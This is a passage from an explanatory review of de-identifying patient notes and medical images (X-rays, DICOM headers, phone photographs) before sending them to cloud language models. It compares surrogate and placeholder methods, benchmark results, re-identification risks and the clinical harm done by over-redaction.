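If a filter numbers people by surname alone, Maria Lindqvist and her husband Erik both become [NAME_1]. The model might then attribute his penicillin allergy to her, and the filter could not separate them afterwards. Beskorovainyi's program compares first names, initials and sex as well as surnames, and gives an ambiguous mention its own number.

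Two people can also receive the same surrogate. Elmahallawy and colleagues ran the earlier system Preempt on 4,589 names and counted 875 of these collisions. Preempt restored 73% of the names correctly. Their own program draws another surrogate if the first is already taken, and it had no collisions.

TIDE 2.0 has no table for checking whether a surrogate is already in use, so two names can receive the same one. In Posada and colleagues' tests, 0.4% of 2,000 invented names collided in this way, and 3.3% of 20,000. Between 35% and 37% of numbers with three to five digits shared a surrogate with another number, because the program lengthens short numbers before encrypting them and then shortens them again. Eight-digit numbers never collided, and Lindqvist's seven-digit record number is also long enough to avoid the problem. A collision can make two patients appear to be one, but it doesn't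 reveal anyone's real name.

The opposite mistake is to give one person two replacements. If "Dr Adam Wilson" becomes "Dr Kevin Chang" and "Wilson" becomes "Patel" a few lines later, the model will treat them as two doctors. RedactOR uses a language model to group mentions of the same person, then looks for an existing replacement in its index. The language model checks whether that replacement fits and writes a new one if it doesn't. "Wilson" should then become "Chang" in both places. TIDE 2.0 gets the same result more simply by replacing each word of a name separately, but a misspelt "Willson" would receive a different surname.

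Singh and colleagues propose measures of consistency for RedactOR's replacements, but they did not measure how well the replacements work. They switched replacement off for their test on 100 i2b2 notes, in which the system had 95.3% recall and 97.7% precision. Its score for finding every name, age, contact detail, number and location, with no partial credit, was 79%.

In their worked example, John Doe and his wife Jane become Michael and Alice Johnson, which preserves their shared surname. But the system leaves the dates of the hospital visit and the follow-up appointment unchanged, although Safe Harbor requires removing them, because the only dates on its list of identifiers are those of birth and death.

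### Surrogates that change the patient

If the filter changes "Maria" to "Mark", the model will probably treat the patient as a man and not mention that some malaria drugs are unsafe during pregnancy. Veil-Then-Reveal picks false first names that match the sex the real name suggests. TIDE 2.0 apparently doesn't, since its example changes Dr Jane Doe to Dr Worthy Polk.

SurrogateShield can do more damage because it treats statements of sex as identifiers and replaces them with entries from a small pool that includes "male", "she/her" and "gender: female". If a 34-year-old woman asks about abdominal pain, the model could therefore receive a question about a man, and its answer might leave out ectopic pregnancy.

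Names also suggest ancestry, which can affect what a model considers likely, rightly or wrongly. SurrogateShield's false names are mostly common Western ones, and Jathanna acknowledges they may not fit the rest of a message from someone with a different background. Veil-Then-Reveal tries to match the real name's origin using lists for 15 regions that use the Latin alphabet. A label such as [FEMALE_NAME_1] would indicate the patient's sex without suggesting a false ancestry.

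### Hiding a missed name among false ones

The strongest privacy argument for surrogates is that they make the identifiers a filter misses harder to recognize. Suppose a filter finds "Maria Lindqvist" at the top of a note but misses "Lindqvist" further down. If it replaces the names it finds with placeholders, the remaining surname is obviously real. If the note is instead about the surrogate "Karen Holt", "Lindqvist" could be another false name or belong to a relative. Researchers call this effect hiding in plain sight.

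*BRATsynthetic* (2022) cites research in which surrogates kept human readers from recognising about 70% of the leaked real identifiers. It also cites a warning that a machine-learning attack could expose two-thirds of leaked identifiers. If a filter leaked 80 identifiers, such an attack could expose about 53 of them, whereas nearly all 80 would stand out among placeholders. Surrogates would still help against a cloud provider, which could run such an attack, but much less than the result for human readers suggests.

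The protection depends on false values that look real, as *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) points out. Several details of the current systems could give them away:

- TIDE 2.0's sample address combines a county in Idaho with the state of New York and a Michigan ZIP code.
- Only 8.5% of Veil-Then-Reveal's false card numbers were valid, so an onlooker could probably recognise most of them as false.
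- If a program draws its false names from a published list, any name that isn't on the list is probably real. "Lindqvist" may well not be on it.

Posada and colleagues say they did not test whether TIDE 2.0's surrogates hide missed identifiers. SurrogateShield's attack test doesn't show whether surrogates do this either, because it measured whether an attacker could recover values the filter had replaced. Jathanna asked a small Claude model to recover 196 values from 100 altered messages. It recovered none from the messages with surrogates and three from those with placeholders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

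Surrogates also make it harder for the hospital to notice missed identifiers. A doctor who glances at a note full of placeholders before sending it can spot a leftover "Lindqvist". In a note full of plausible names, the doctor would have to compare each name with the original.

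## Finding identifiers in images

A filter for text does nothing to a picture. Suppose that Lindqvist's doctor wants to ask the cloud model about her chest X-ray, and that Lindqvist, at home, photographs a lab report and a new rash on her forearm to show a chatbot. These files can reveal whose they are in four places:

| Place | Chest X-ray | Phone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attached data | Name, birth date, record number, hospital, date | Time, phone model, often the location |
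| Burned-in text (writing that is part of the pixels) | A name or date in a corner | Everything printed on the report; a hospital wristband |
| Visible features | Seldom any | Face, tattoo, the view from a window |
| Anatomy | The shape of the chest | Hands, ears, the pattern of moles |

### The header of a hospital scan

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Each file contains the pixels and a header of numbered fields. Field (0010,0010) contains the patient's name, for example, and (0010,0030) the date of birth. Part 15 of the DICOM standard lists the sensitive fields and specifies whether a program should delete each one, empty it or fill it with a dummy value. Michie and Doran (2025) describe in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* how they turned that list, field by field, into a script for XNAT, a platform that many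 universities use to manage research images.

Fields with a fixed meaning are easy to clean, but free-text fields are harder because staff can type a name or an address into "Additional Patient History". Manufacturers also add private fields that no public standard defines, and a software update can change what those fields contain. The right action for some fields depends on the type of scan. A careless replacement can also break the file. Michie and Doran have received scans in which a hospital had written "ANON" in the date field, which is likely to make other programs fail.

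A doctor with a question about one X-ray can avoid most of this by exporting the picture as an ordinary image file, which leaves out the DICOM header, and typing in the patient's age and symptoms. But scan viewers often show header details on top of the picture, and the export can turn those details into pixels. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection*, made 200 test images this way. Most contained 10 to 30 pieces of text, and some had as many as 41.

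### From pixels to a mask

Say that the exported X-ray has "LINDQVIST MARIA", "DOB 14-06-1978", "SEMI-UPRIGHT" and the letter "L" around its edges. A typical program deals with them in four steps:

1. Text detection: it draws a box around each line of writing.
2. Character recognition, usually called OCR: it turns the pixels in each box into letters and digits.
3. Decision: patterns, a tagger or a language model pick out the text that identifies someone, as they would in a note.
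4. Masking: it paints over the boxes that contain identifiers.

An error in one step limits the steps after it. If the detector overlooks a line of text, the later steps cannot find a name in it. Programs that check only fixed positions fail when another manufacturer's machine prints the name elsewhere. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* warns that the date on a chest X-ray can be so faint that people miss it too. A detector can also split one line into two boxes. Truong and colleagues give an example in which "Physician" and "Charlotte Lu" ended up in separate boxes, so the decision step could no longer determine whether Lu was the doctor or the patient.

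Misread characters are a problem mainly when they make an identifier look like something else. A language model would probably still recognise "L1NDQVIST MAR1A" as a name, and the mask covers the whole box however badly the program has read the text. But in one test a model read the date 20160730 as 28168730, which looks like a study number and could therefore stay in the picture.

The last two steps can also damage the medical content. One program misclassified "SEMI-UPRIGHT", the patient's position during the X-ray, as an identifier and covered it. Other programs painted over part of the anatomy.

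### The MIDI-B benchmark

Those last mistakes come from the Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B), a competition that the US National Cancer Institute and two partners held in 2024. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers took real scans that were already de-identified and inserted invented names, dates and numbers, mostly into the headers. An answer key listed every action a program should take, including which harmless text it should keep for researchers. Eighty people registered, and ten teams completed the final test on 29,660 images from 322 patients.

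The teams' scores, meaning the share of actions they carried out correctly, ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%. Very little of that depended on burned-in text:

| Action | Number in the answer key | Fewest errors | Most errors | Errors by the winning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove identifying text from the header | 5,816 | 103 | 1,338 | 142 |
| Keep harmless text in the header | 254,949 | 131 | 3,587 | 196 |
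| Hide burned-in identifiers | 15 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Leave other pixels unchanged | 29,471 | 0 | 864 | 7 |

The winning team failed to hide 11 of the 15 burned-in items. Missing all 15 would have lowered a team's score by less than 0.003 percentage points, because the key contained 581,265 actions. The team with 1,338 errors in the first row left identifying text in 23% of the header entries it should have cleaned and still scored 99.68%. When Pei and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weight for each of the ten kinds of action, the winner dropped to 92.39% and another team came first with 99.79%.

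For a hospital choosing a filter, the first and third rows are therefore more useful than the overall score. However, 15 items are too few to rank the teams, and four teams hid all 15.

### What rules achieved in the XNAT entry

Michie and Doran's entry came last, with 97.91%, largely because a technical incompatibility had prevented them from getting feedback before the final test. After they corrected their script, it scored 99.61% on the organisers' follow-up service. Their own estimate is 99.81%, which excludes tasks they don't regard as de-identification and errors they attribute to the answer key.

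Michie and Doran's script applied simple rules to the headers. It deleted the patient's name and number wherever else they appeared, all text after the words "for", "by", "at", "to" or "on", most dates, and any run of nine or more digits and punctuation marks. They write in their abstract that these rules removed every name, but in their discussion they mention two names that survived in deeply nested fields. The rules failed mainly on addresses, and the ones that remained could have exposed 21 patients, which they call unacceptable.

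Rules like these also delete medical content. One scan in the competition had the description "BREAST^ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722". Deleting everything after the first "for" removes the invented Social Security number, but also the reason for the scan. (Another team's program managed the reverse and deleted "for MASS" while leaving the number.)

To catch the addresses, Michie and Doran added trained models after the rules. The first pair of models recognised only parts of an address, removing the street name, town and state from "908 E Maryland Ln Laurel, MT 59044" but leaving the house number and ZIP code. The number of header entries with a leftover identifier stayed at 46, while wrong deletions rose from 372 to 500. A tagger trained on clinical notes reduced the leftovers to 28, with 498 to 627 wrong deletions depending on how many fields it checked. Both versions lowered the overall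 score, since MIDI-B counts a lost harmless word as heavily as a leaked address. A hospital sending images to an outside company might well prefer the tagger.

Burned-in text remained the weak point. The team used the image version of Microsoft's Presidio, which failed on 17 of 26 burned-in items in the follow-up test and altered pixels in 106 of the 402 cases where it should have left them alone. In routine work, the team avoids the problem by using software that rejects ultrasound and other types of image that often have burned-in text, and staff at the hospitals that send scans look at every one first. A doctor with a single X-ray can look it over for text in a few seconds.

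### Separate tools or one multimodal model

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so it could in principle take over all four steps. Truong and colleagues at the drug company Bayer tested this on 1,000 scans with invented text added, including 1,550 identifiers. In their best arrangement, a detector trained on similar images found the text, the free program EasyOCR read it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decided what was identifying. This combination located 98.1% of the identifiers with a precision of 98.7%.

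GPT-4o performed worst when used alone. It missed about 77 of the 779 images that contained an identifier, and about 5% of the images caused processing errors. It also gave no coordinates, so its output could show that a scan contained a name but not where to mask it. All the arrangements outperformed Presidio, which located only 30% of the identifiers. On the 200 images exported from a viewer, the best arrangement's recall was 96.4% with its original prompt.

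A second Bayer study asked whether a multimodal model should at least replace EasyOCR. Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, kept the trained detector and compared three models on 550 exported images with 1,428 identifiers:

| Model that makes the decision | Who reads the text | Recall | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
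| GPT-4o | EasyOCR | 98.5% | 98.1% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | 97.7% | 97.9% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EasyOCR | 98.8% | 96.7% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model itself | 98.5% | 96.3% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | EasyOCR | 85.8% | 71.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | The model itself | 84.3% | 75.1% | 14.1 |

GPT-4o reads text much more accurately than EasyOCR. On the earlier set of 1,000 scans, it got 3% of words wrong, compared with 29% for EasyOCR. But the difference hardly affected the final result, probably because the program only has to classify the text in a box. More accurate reading helped a little on that earlier set, where some of the text was pale or partly hidden.

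The choice of model mattered much more, and the results are discouraging for building a filter. GPT-4o and Gemini are cloud models, so the unmasked image would have to leave the hospital. Only Qwen ran on the researchers' own machine, and it missed about one identifier in seven. It also confused patients' numbers with study numbers and marked empty labels such as "PATIENT NAME". All three models are now old, and a newer local model, or one trained on the hospital's own scans, may do considerably better.

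### Masking or filling in

A hospital that doesn't trust a local model to decide which text identifies a patient can cover all the text in an image. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Redaction to Restoration* and save the removed text in a separate file. On 29,876 images with invented text, their masks had a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 85.4%, so even a program that tries to remove all text leaves some behind. Covering everything also removes measurements and the "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side. Without that letter, a reader may be unable to tell whether an X-ray has been flipped or the patient is one of the few whose heart is on the right.

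Text in an image is usually masked with a solid box. Blurring is less safe because software can sometimes reconstruct the text. Kline and colleagues use inpainting, which fills the box with plausible tissue. One method works inwards from the edge of the box and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of its known neighbours. Another uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to create the missing area. After either method, a second model could still tell MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound apart more than 99% of the time. This test is very easy and doesn't show whether a small fracture under the text would still be visible.

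Inpainting makes sense for researchers who are training a model and don't want it to learn from black boxes. For a question about one patient, it has the same drawback as a surrogate in a note, because the false part looks real. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a related test of nine commercial models on 219 images in which researchers had erased an abnormality and filled the gap. The models still reported the abnormality in 41% to 62% of these images, compared with 9% to 31% of images that had never contained one. They may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on traces of the edit. Either way, a visible box is better for Lindqvist's X-ray, since it shows that something was removed and the doctor can tell the model what it covers.

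### A photographed lab report

Nearly everything useful on a lab report is text, so Lindqvist doesn't have to send the picture. A program on her phone or laptop can extract the text, run it through a text filter and send only the result. This leaves out the photograph's metadata, the laboratory's logo and the barcode.

Reading the text is again the weak step. If a table has labels in one column and values in another, a program that reads them in the wrong order can separate "Date of birth" from the date, and a filter that relies on the label may then miss it. If the program reads "4471902" as "447I902", a pattern for seven digits no longer matches. As in typed notes, names and addresses in running text are the hardest to catch, according to *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (2025). Misreading can also corrupt the medical content. A potassium of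 4.1 that loses its decimal point is easy to notice because 41 is impossible, but a 3 read as an 8 might go unnoticed.

If Lindqvist still wants to send the picture, she has to cover the identifiers herself or use a program that does. Text detectors look for letters and digits, so they can miss barcodes, which often encode a specimen or record number that any phone can read. A solid box drawn over the name hides it only if the program saves the box as part of the picture. A translucent highlighter may leave the name legible if someone raises the contrast.

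### A photograph of a rash

The photograph of Lindqvist's forearm may contain no text, but the file can still reveal where she lives. Phone cameras save the time and the phone's model with each picture, and also the coordinates if the owner has given the camera access to them. Only some apps delete these details before sending the picture. Cropping may not delete them, and some editing programs have left a small preview of the uncropped picture in the file. One crude remedy is to take a screenshot of the photograph, which creates a new file without the original coordinates.

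A photo taken during a hospital visit may also show the patient's wristband. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, trained a multimodal model to draw boxes around private text in ordinary photographs as well as scans. Unlike GPT-4o in the Bayer test, it returns coordinates, and users can define in the prompt what counts as private. Its F1 was at least 0.94 for every type of information, from names to medical record numbers. But the team made its test images by adding flat, straight text to existing pictures. A wristband curves around the arm, and a sleeve or shadow often hides part of it, so a name on a wristband is probably harder to find.

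Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier work on de-identifying images dealt with faces. A program can fairly easily find and cover a whole face looking at the camera. Tattoos, jewellery and backgrounds are much more varied. The text detectors described above would miss an anchor tattooed next to the rash, or the harbour outside Lindqvist's window. One could ask a local multimodal model to look for such things, but a program that covers birthmarks, scars and unusual moles to protect the patient will sometimes cover the mark she is asking about.

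Close cropping solves most of this, and Lindqvist can do it without special software. If she crops too loosely, the tattoo stays in the image sent to the model, but if she crops too tightly, the image won't show where on the arm the rash is or whether it has spread to the hand.

### Recognising a person from the anatomy

A patient's body can identify them even after all text is removed from an image and the background is covered. Head scans are the clearest case, because a computer can use one to build a three-dimensional model of the face and compare it with photographs. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes how quickly this matching improved. A test with Google's 2009 photo software matched 27.5% of faces reconstructed from CT scans. In 2019, a team led by Christopher Schwarz matched 70 of 84 people (83%) from MRI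 scans, and two years later it matched 97% of 157 people. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface* (2025), Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues matched 203 of 207 people (98%). The best reported rates for other scans are lower, at 78% to 83% for CT and 42% for PET, according to *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans*.

These attacks need a detailed scan of most of the head. A doctor who sends a single horizontal slice through the brain reveals much less, though a slice down the middle of the head shows the profile of the face.

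Researchers who share whole scans usually deface them first, which means removing, blurring or replacing the face. In the 2025 test, the match rate fell to 8.2% with one program and 11.6% with another. Those figures overstate the risk from a stranger, because the software only had to choose among 207 people. Jwa and colleagues started with a match rate of about 10% among 157 people and simulated larger groups. The rate fell to 0.8% among 6,500 people, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area, and to 0.03% among 865,000. However, an attacker can paste an average face onto a defaced scan before matching it, which raised the rate to as much as 38% in the group of 157 and to 8.6% in the simulated group of 6,500.

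Defacing also leaves the rest of the head intact. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a study from the same year that tested four defacing methods and still re-identified people 66% to 73% of the time by comparing their brains. *Development of a defacing algorithm* notes that teeth could in principle identify someone too. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) classed unaltered MRI and CT scans of the whole head as identifiable. The experts rated defaced scans as less identifiable, but only for people without visible abnormalities, because an unusual bone can be recognisable by itself.

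Chest X-rays are also distinctive, even though they show no face. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a neural network can check whether two X-rays taken years apart belong to the same patient. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) propose a remedy for research collections. Their model gathers the patient-specific part of an X-ray into one component and swaps it for another patient's. A doctor asking about Lindqvist's lungs could hardly use this method, because the altered X-ray would partly show another patient.

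Someone can match a brain scan or chest X-ray to a person only if they already have another scan of that person. Photographs of faces are common online, while named X-rays are mostly in hospitals and archives. A cloud provider that received two unnamed X-rays of Lindqvist could perhaps tell that they showed the same woman, but it would need a third, named X-ray to learn who she was.

### What a covered face or patch of skin would have shown

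How much defacing reduces a scan's medical usefulness depends on what the scan is for. The effect on brain measurements is small. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports that a large Alzheimer's study tested four methods on 183 scans and found the effects on its measurements small enough to adopt one of them, mri_reface, which replaces the patient's face with an average one. The effect can be larger when planning radiotherapy for a tumour of the head or neck. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* reports that when mri_reface was used on head-and-neck scans, the calculated radiation doses agreed much less well with those from the original scans, probably because the average face fitted these patients poorly. Kline and colleagues warn that removing the face or skull can also hide disease outside the brain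 and the position of medical devices.

In photographs, the face often shows the signs a doctor needs to make a diagnosis. The rash of lupus typically crosses the cheeks and nose but spares the folds beside the mouth, which helps a doctor distinguish it from rosacea. Shingles on the tip of the nose is a sign that the eye may be at risk. Lindqvist has Graves' disease, which can make the eyes bulge and the upper lids draw back, so the traditional black bar across the eyes would cover what her doctor needs to see. A close crop of the eyes would keep these signs and remove most of the face, although people who know her well might still recognise her.

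## What over-redaction does to the answer

Text filters can hide medical signs too. Suppose that a cautious filter removes the eight usual identifiers from Lindqvist's note, and also her age, the country, her job and the "Graves'" of Graves' disease. The cloud model then receives this:

> [NAME], [AGE], MRN [ID], seen [DATE] at [HOSPITAL]. Referred by [NAME]; history of [NAME] disease. Returned from [PLACE] on [DATE]. Fever since [DATE]. Works as a [JOB].

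Her doctor wanted to know what might explain the fever. With the original note, a good answer would put malaria near the top of the list because of her trip to Manaus and the timing of the fever. The most dangerous form of malaria can kill within days, so she needs a blood test at once. Her thyroid condition, Graves' disease, raises another possibility, because the usual drugs for it occasionally stop the body from making enough of the white blood cells that fight infection, and a fever is often the first sign. If the note says only "[NAME] disease", it contains nothing that would lead a model to suggest asking about those drugs or checking her white cell count.

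The redacted note shows only that someone went somewhere and now has a fever. A model might still mention malaria in a long list, or ask where the patient had been. For most of these details, a different choice by the filter would have kept the useful part:

| Detail | What the model needs from it | What would have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Manaus, Brazil | Travel to a malaria region | "The Brazilian Amazon" |
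| 20 and 27 February | Seven days between return and fever | Dates shifted by the same amount, or "seven days after return" |
| Graves' disease | Thyroid disease, and perhaps the drugs for it | Leaving it in |
| 47 | The likely causes at that age | Leaving it in, as Safe Harbor allows |
| Harbour pilot | Contact with ships' crews from abroad | "Boards foreign ships for work" |

Precision measures only some of this damage. Under the usual reading of Safe Harbor, the city and the dates are identifiers, so an evaluator counts removing them as correct. A filter with 100% precision could therefore still hide the seven days.

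What a tagger removes depends largely on the rules people followed when marking its training notes. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from Antwerp whose rules are meant to preserve medical clues. Annotators leave countries in, as in "The patient went on holiday to Morocco", but mark anything smaller, so "Brazil" would stay and "Manaus" would go. They also leave in regions that cross national borders and have more than 100,000 inhabitants, so the malaria clue would probably have survived if Lindqvist's doctor had written "the Amazon".

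The same rules keep the words "burn centre" and mark only the hospital's name. After the tagger finds an age, the toolkit gives it in whole years from the age of 12, but in days for babies up to 28 days old, because a paediatrician would learn very little from "0 years old". The toolkit does treat jobs as identifiers, so it would remove "harbour pilot".

### Wrong removals that change the meaning

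Many wrong removals do no harm. If a filter deletes a clinic's fax number or the word "communication", the model's answer will hardly change. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tried to find out how many do matter. They used 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research collection of American hospital records. On each set they examined three programs:

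- Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which rewrote each text on the team's own machines.
- ClinicalBERT, a tagger trained on the i2b2 notes. On the letters, the team ran Presidio after it.
- Deidentify, a toolkit that combines a tagger with patterns.

For each program and set, the team drew 500 wrongly removed words at random. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal had changed clinical information, for example by deleting a drug's name, a dose or the "stop" in "stop smoking". Physicians then rated a change as serious if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

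| Text and program | Wrongly removed words | Changed clinical meaning, of 500 reviewed | Serious, of those | Rough total that changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 89 (18%) | 67 | 430 |
| Letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 14 (3%) | 10 | 830 |
| Letters, Deidentify | 18,485 | 22 (4%) | 15 | 810 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 252 (50%) | 195 | 25,000 |
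| Summaries, ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 (53%) | 218 | 8,700 |
| Summaries, Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 (89%) | 387 | 28,000 |

The language model probably did less damage to the letters overall than ClinicalBERT with Presidio. Its wrong removals changed clinical meaning far more often than the taggers' did, but it made less than a tenth as many as ClinicalBERT with Presidio. The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies each program's wrong removals by the share that changed clinical meaning. The result is about two damaged words per letter for the language model and four for the combined tagger.

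These totals are rough. The combined tagger's total is based on 14 words, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 450 to 1,400. The language model's range is about 350 to 510.

The taggers' low percentages on the letters are also partly due to the scoring. The team did not count doctors' and clinics' details as identifiers and used a prompt instructing the language model to leave them in, but the taggers had learned to remove all names. As a result, 328 of the combined tagger's 500 reviewed words were details of doctors or clinics, compared with 180 of the language model's. Without those words, the share that changed clinical meaning would be 8% for the combined tagger and 28% for the language model.

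On the discharge summaries the order is reversed, and the language model seems to have done about three times as much damage as ClinicalBERT. But ClinicalBERT had seen the MIMIC notes during its early training, which may have helped it. The team also labelled roughly 550 whole passages from the summaries by hand and found that the language model had changed the clinical meaning of only 10, compared with 37 for ClinicalBERT and 59 for Deidentify. Both results could be right if the language model sometimes dropped a long stretch of text at once, which would remove many words but affect few passages.

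Physicians judged 68% to 87% of the clinically relevant changes to be serious, regardless of which program did best. Smaller language models may well do worse than Llama 3.3, since Kuo and colleagues found that they often over-redacted the Oxford reports.

### Why diagnosis codes miss the damage

Having physicians read thousands of removals is expensive, so researchers have looked for an automatic measure. Pissarra and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that uses ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diseases and conditions. A trained model predicts the codes for the original note and for the redacted one. The score is the number of codes the two versions share, divided by the number that appear in either.

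Suppose the model assigns two codes to Lindqvist's note, one for fever and one for Graves' disease. If the filter deletes "Graves'", only the fever code remains and the score falls to 1/2. If the filter instead deletes the city and all the dates, both codes remain and the score is 2/2, even though the note has lost the details that suggested malaria. Deleting a dose, test result, family history or work history often leaves the codes unchanged too.

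Aghakasiri and colleagues measured the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between this score and their own hand labels. On the letters it was −0.34, so letters with better scores had, if anything, lost more clinical information. On the summaries it was 0.04, practically no relationship.

They then built an alternative program that lines up the two versions of a note, cuts them into pieces of 20 tokens, and asks a language model whether each piece has lost or changed anything clinically meaningful. This check correlated much better with the hand labels, at 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries. It also ranked ClinicalBERT with Presidio first on the letters, where the code score had ranked it last.

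The new check also has weaknesses. When it examined Llama's work on the summaries, it raised 72 alarms in the labelled passages, of which only 8 were correct. Its instructions class dates as clinically irrelevant unless they reveal the year of birth, and one worked example is a note with the date of a fever removed. The check would therefore pass Lindqvist's note even with the seven days removed. The instructions also class location identifiers as clinically irrelevant, so the check might not flag the loss of Manaus either.

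### Questions with nothing to remove

A simpler way to catch over-redaction is to give a filter text with no identifiers, because anything it removes is then a mistake. Weatherhead, Golovko and McCaffrey (2026), in *ASQ-PHI*, included such text in the set of short clinical questions that Burkin used. They had in mind a hospital whose language model is covered by a business associate agreement but uses a web search that isn't, so a filter has to remove identifiers from the question before it reaches the search.

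Of the 1,051 questions, 832 contain identifiers and 219 contain none. The 219 imitate the phrasing of the others and include ages under 90, diagnoses and drugs. GPT-4o, which wrote and labelled the questions, was instructed not to label diseases named after people as identifiers, so a filter that deletes "Graves'" from the name of the disease makes a detectable error. Three clinicians or comparable experts each checked 100 questions. They found 96% of the questions plausible and 98% of the labels correct.

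Precision is of little use for the 219 questions because it is zero if a filter marks anything and undefined if it marks nothing. Weatherhead and colleagues therefore measure the share of these questions in which a filter marks anything, so a filter that marks something in 22 of them has an over-redaction rate of 10%. The rate shows how often a filter interferes with harmless questions, but a deleted diagnosis counts the same as a deleted "the". The benchmark also has no answers or search results to show whether a deletion mattered.

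Hellemans and colleagues used all 1,051 questions and measured how much harmless text each of seven programs removed. These are the results for five of them:

| Program | Identifying text found | Harmless text removed | Harmless text removed, ignoring ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDeID, English version | 98.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| GLiNER | 96.3% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| RoBERTa tagger trained on i2b2 notes | 95.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
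| Philter | 70.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 63.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The team added the last column because ASQ-PHI treats ages under 90 as harmless, while some of the programs treat every age as an identifier. This makes the comparison fairer, but it hides a loss that matters to anyone who wants a medical answer. Ages appear in 878 of the questions, and GLiNER removed almost all of the age text, while MedDeID removed about 73% of it. A doctor who uses MedDeID also needs its replacement step, which puts the age back at a suitable level of detail.

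A filter that removes little from short questions may remove far more from other text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter deleted 11.5% of the harmless text in 100 Dutch notes from a general practice. The researchers' own tagger, trained on Dutch hospital notes, deleted 0.3%. In the hospital notes, more than two-thirds of what that tagger wrongly removed was extra characters at the edges of real identifiers, which probably matters less to the reader than a missing diagnosis.

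### Comparing the replies

None of these measures shows whether redaction makes a model's reply worse. The direct test is to compare the model's replies to the original and redacted prompts. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) did this with invented documents full of personal details and with configuration files that contained passwords. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small local model, answered each prompt with and without placeholders, and a judge model picked the better reply.

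| Prompts | Judge | Preferred the reply to the original | Preferred the reply to the redacted version | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal documents | Qwen 3.5 4B | 78% | 22% | 50 |
| Configuration files | Qwen 3.5 4B | 80% | 20% | 50 |
| Personal documents | Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 20% | 20 |

Agyemang and colleagues describe this loss as modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much worse a reply is. A judge with a slight preference for replies with real names would choose them nearly every time. The researchers also don't report whether the program put the real names back before the judge compared the replies. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from placeholders that a user of the finished product would never see. The samples are small, the prompts come from templates and none are medical questions, so the result is weak evidence about a doctor's use of a much stronger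 cloud model.

In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found much less harm. They trained small classifiers on original texts and tested them on redacted ones. One task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Although the documents contained 86 private details on average, the best classifier scored 0.86 on the originals and 0.84 to 0.86 on the redacted versions, depending on the kind of mask. The medical task was to sort doctors' remarks in consultations into 20 categories by purpose. Across both tasks, they report little loss in most conditions.

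The two findings are consistent because the tasks depend on different parts of the text. One remark in the medical task introduces a 54-year-old woman with facial pain, and the redaction program mistook "54-year-old" for a date and masked it. The remark's purpose is just as clear without her age, but someone looking for the cause of the pain would want to know it, because giant cell arteritis, which can cause blindness, almost never occurs before 50. The tasks are also scored differently. A classification is marked right or wrong, so its score won't show that a reply has merely become vaguer, while a judge comparing two replies will detect the change.

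Redaction is likely to do little harm when the evidence for an answer is spread through a long text, and more harm when the answer depends on one or two details, as it does when diagnosing a fever in a traveller.

### Tests on medical text

Direct tests on medical questions seem to be scarce. The closest uses real notes but asks a model to extract information, not to give a diagnosis. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, had GPT-4 look for unstable housing in the notes of pregnant patients at Providence, an American hospital group. They then repeated the task on de-identified versions of the same notes:

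| Notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 93.6% |
| De-identified | 70.4% | 93.9% |

After de-identification, GPT-4 missed about 30 of every hundred cases of unstable housing, up from 22, but its positive findings were as reliable as before. Ralevski and colleagues had expected some loss because de-identification obscures dates and places. The name of a shelter, for instance, may be the only sign in a note that a patient has no home. A newer model might make better use of the remaining hints, but it couldn't recover a detail that the note no longer contains.

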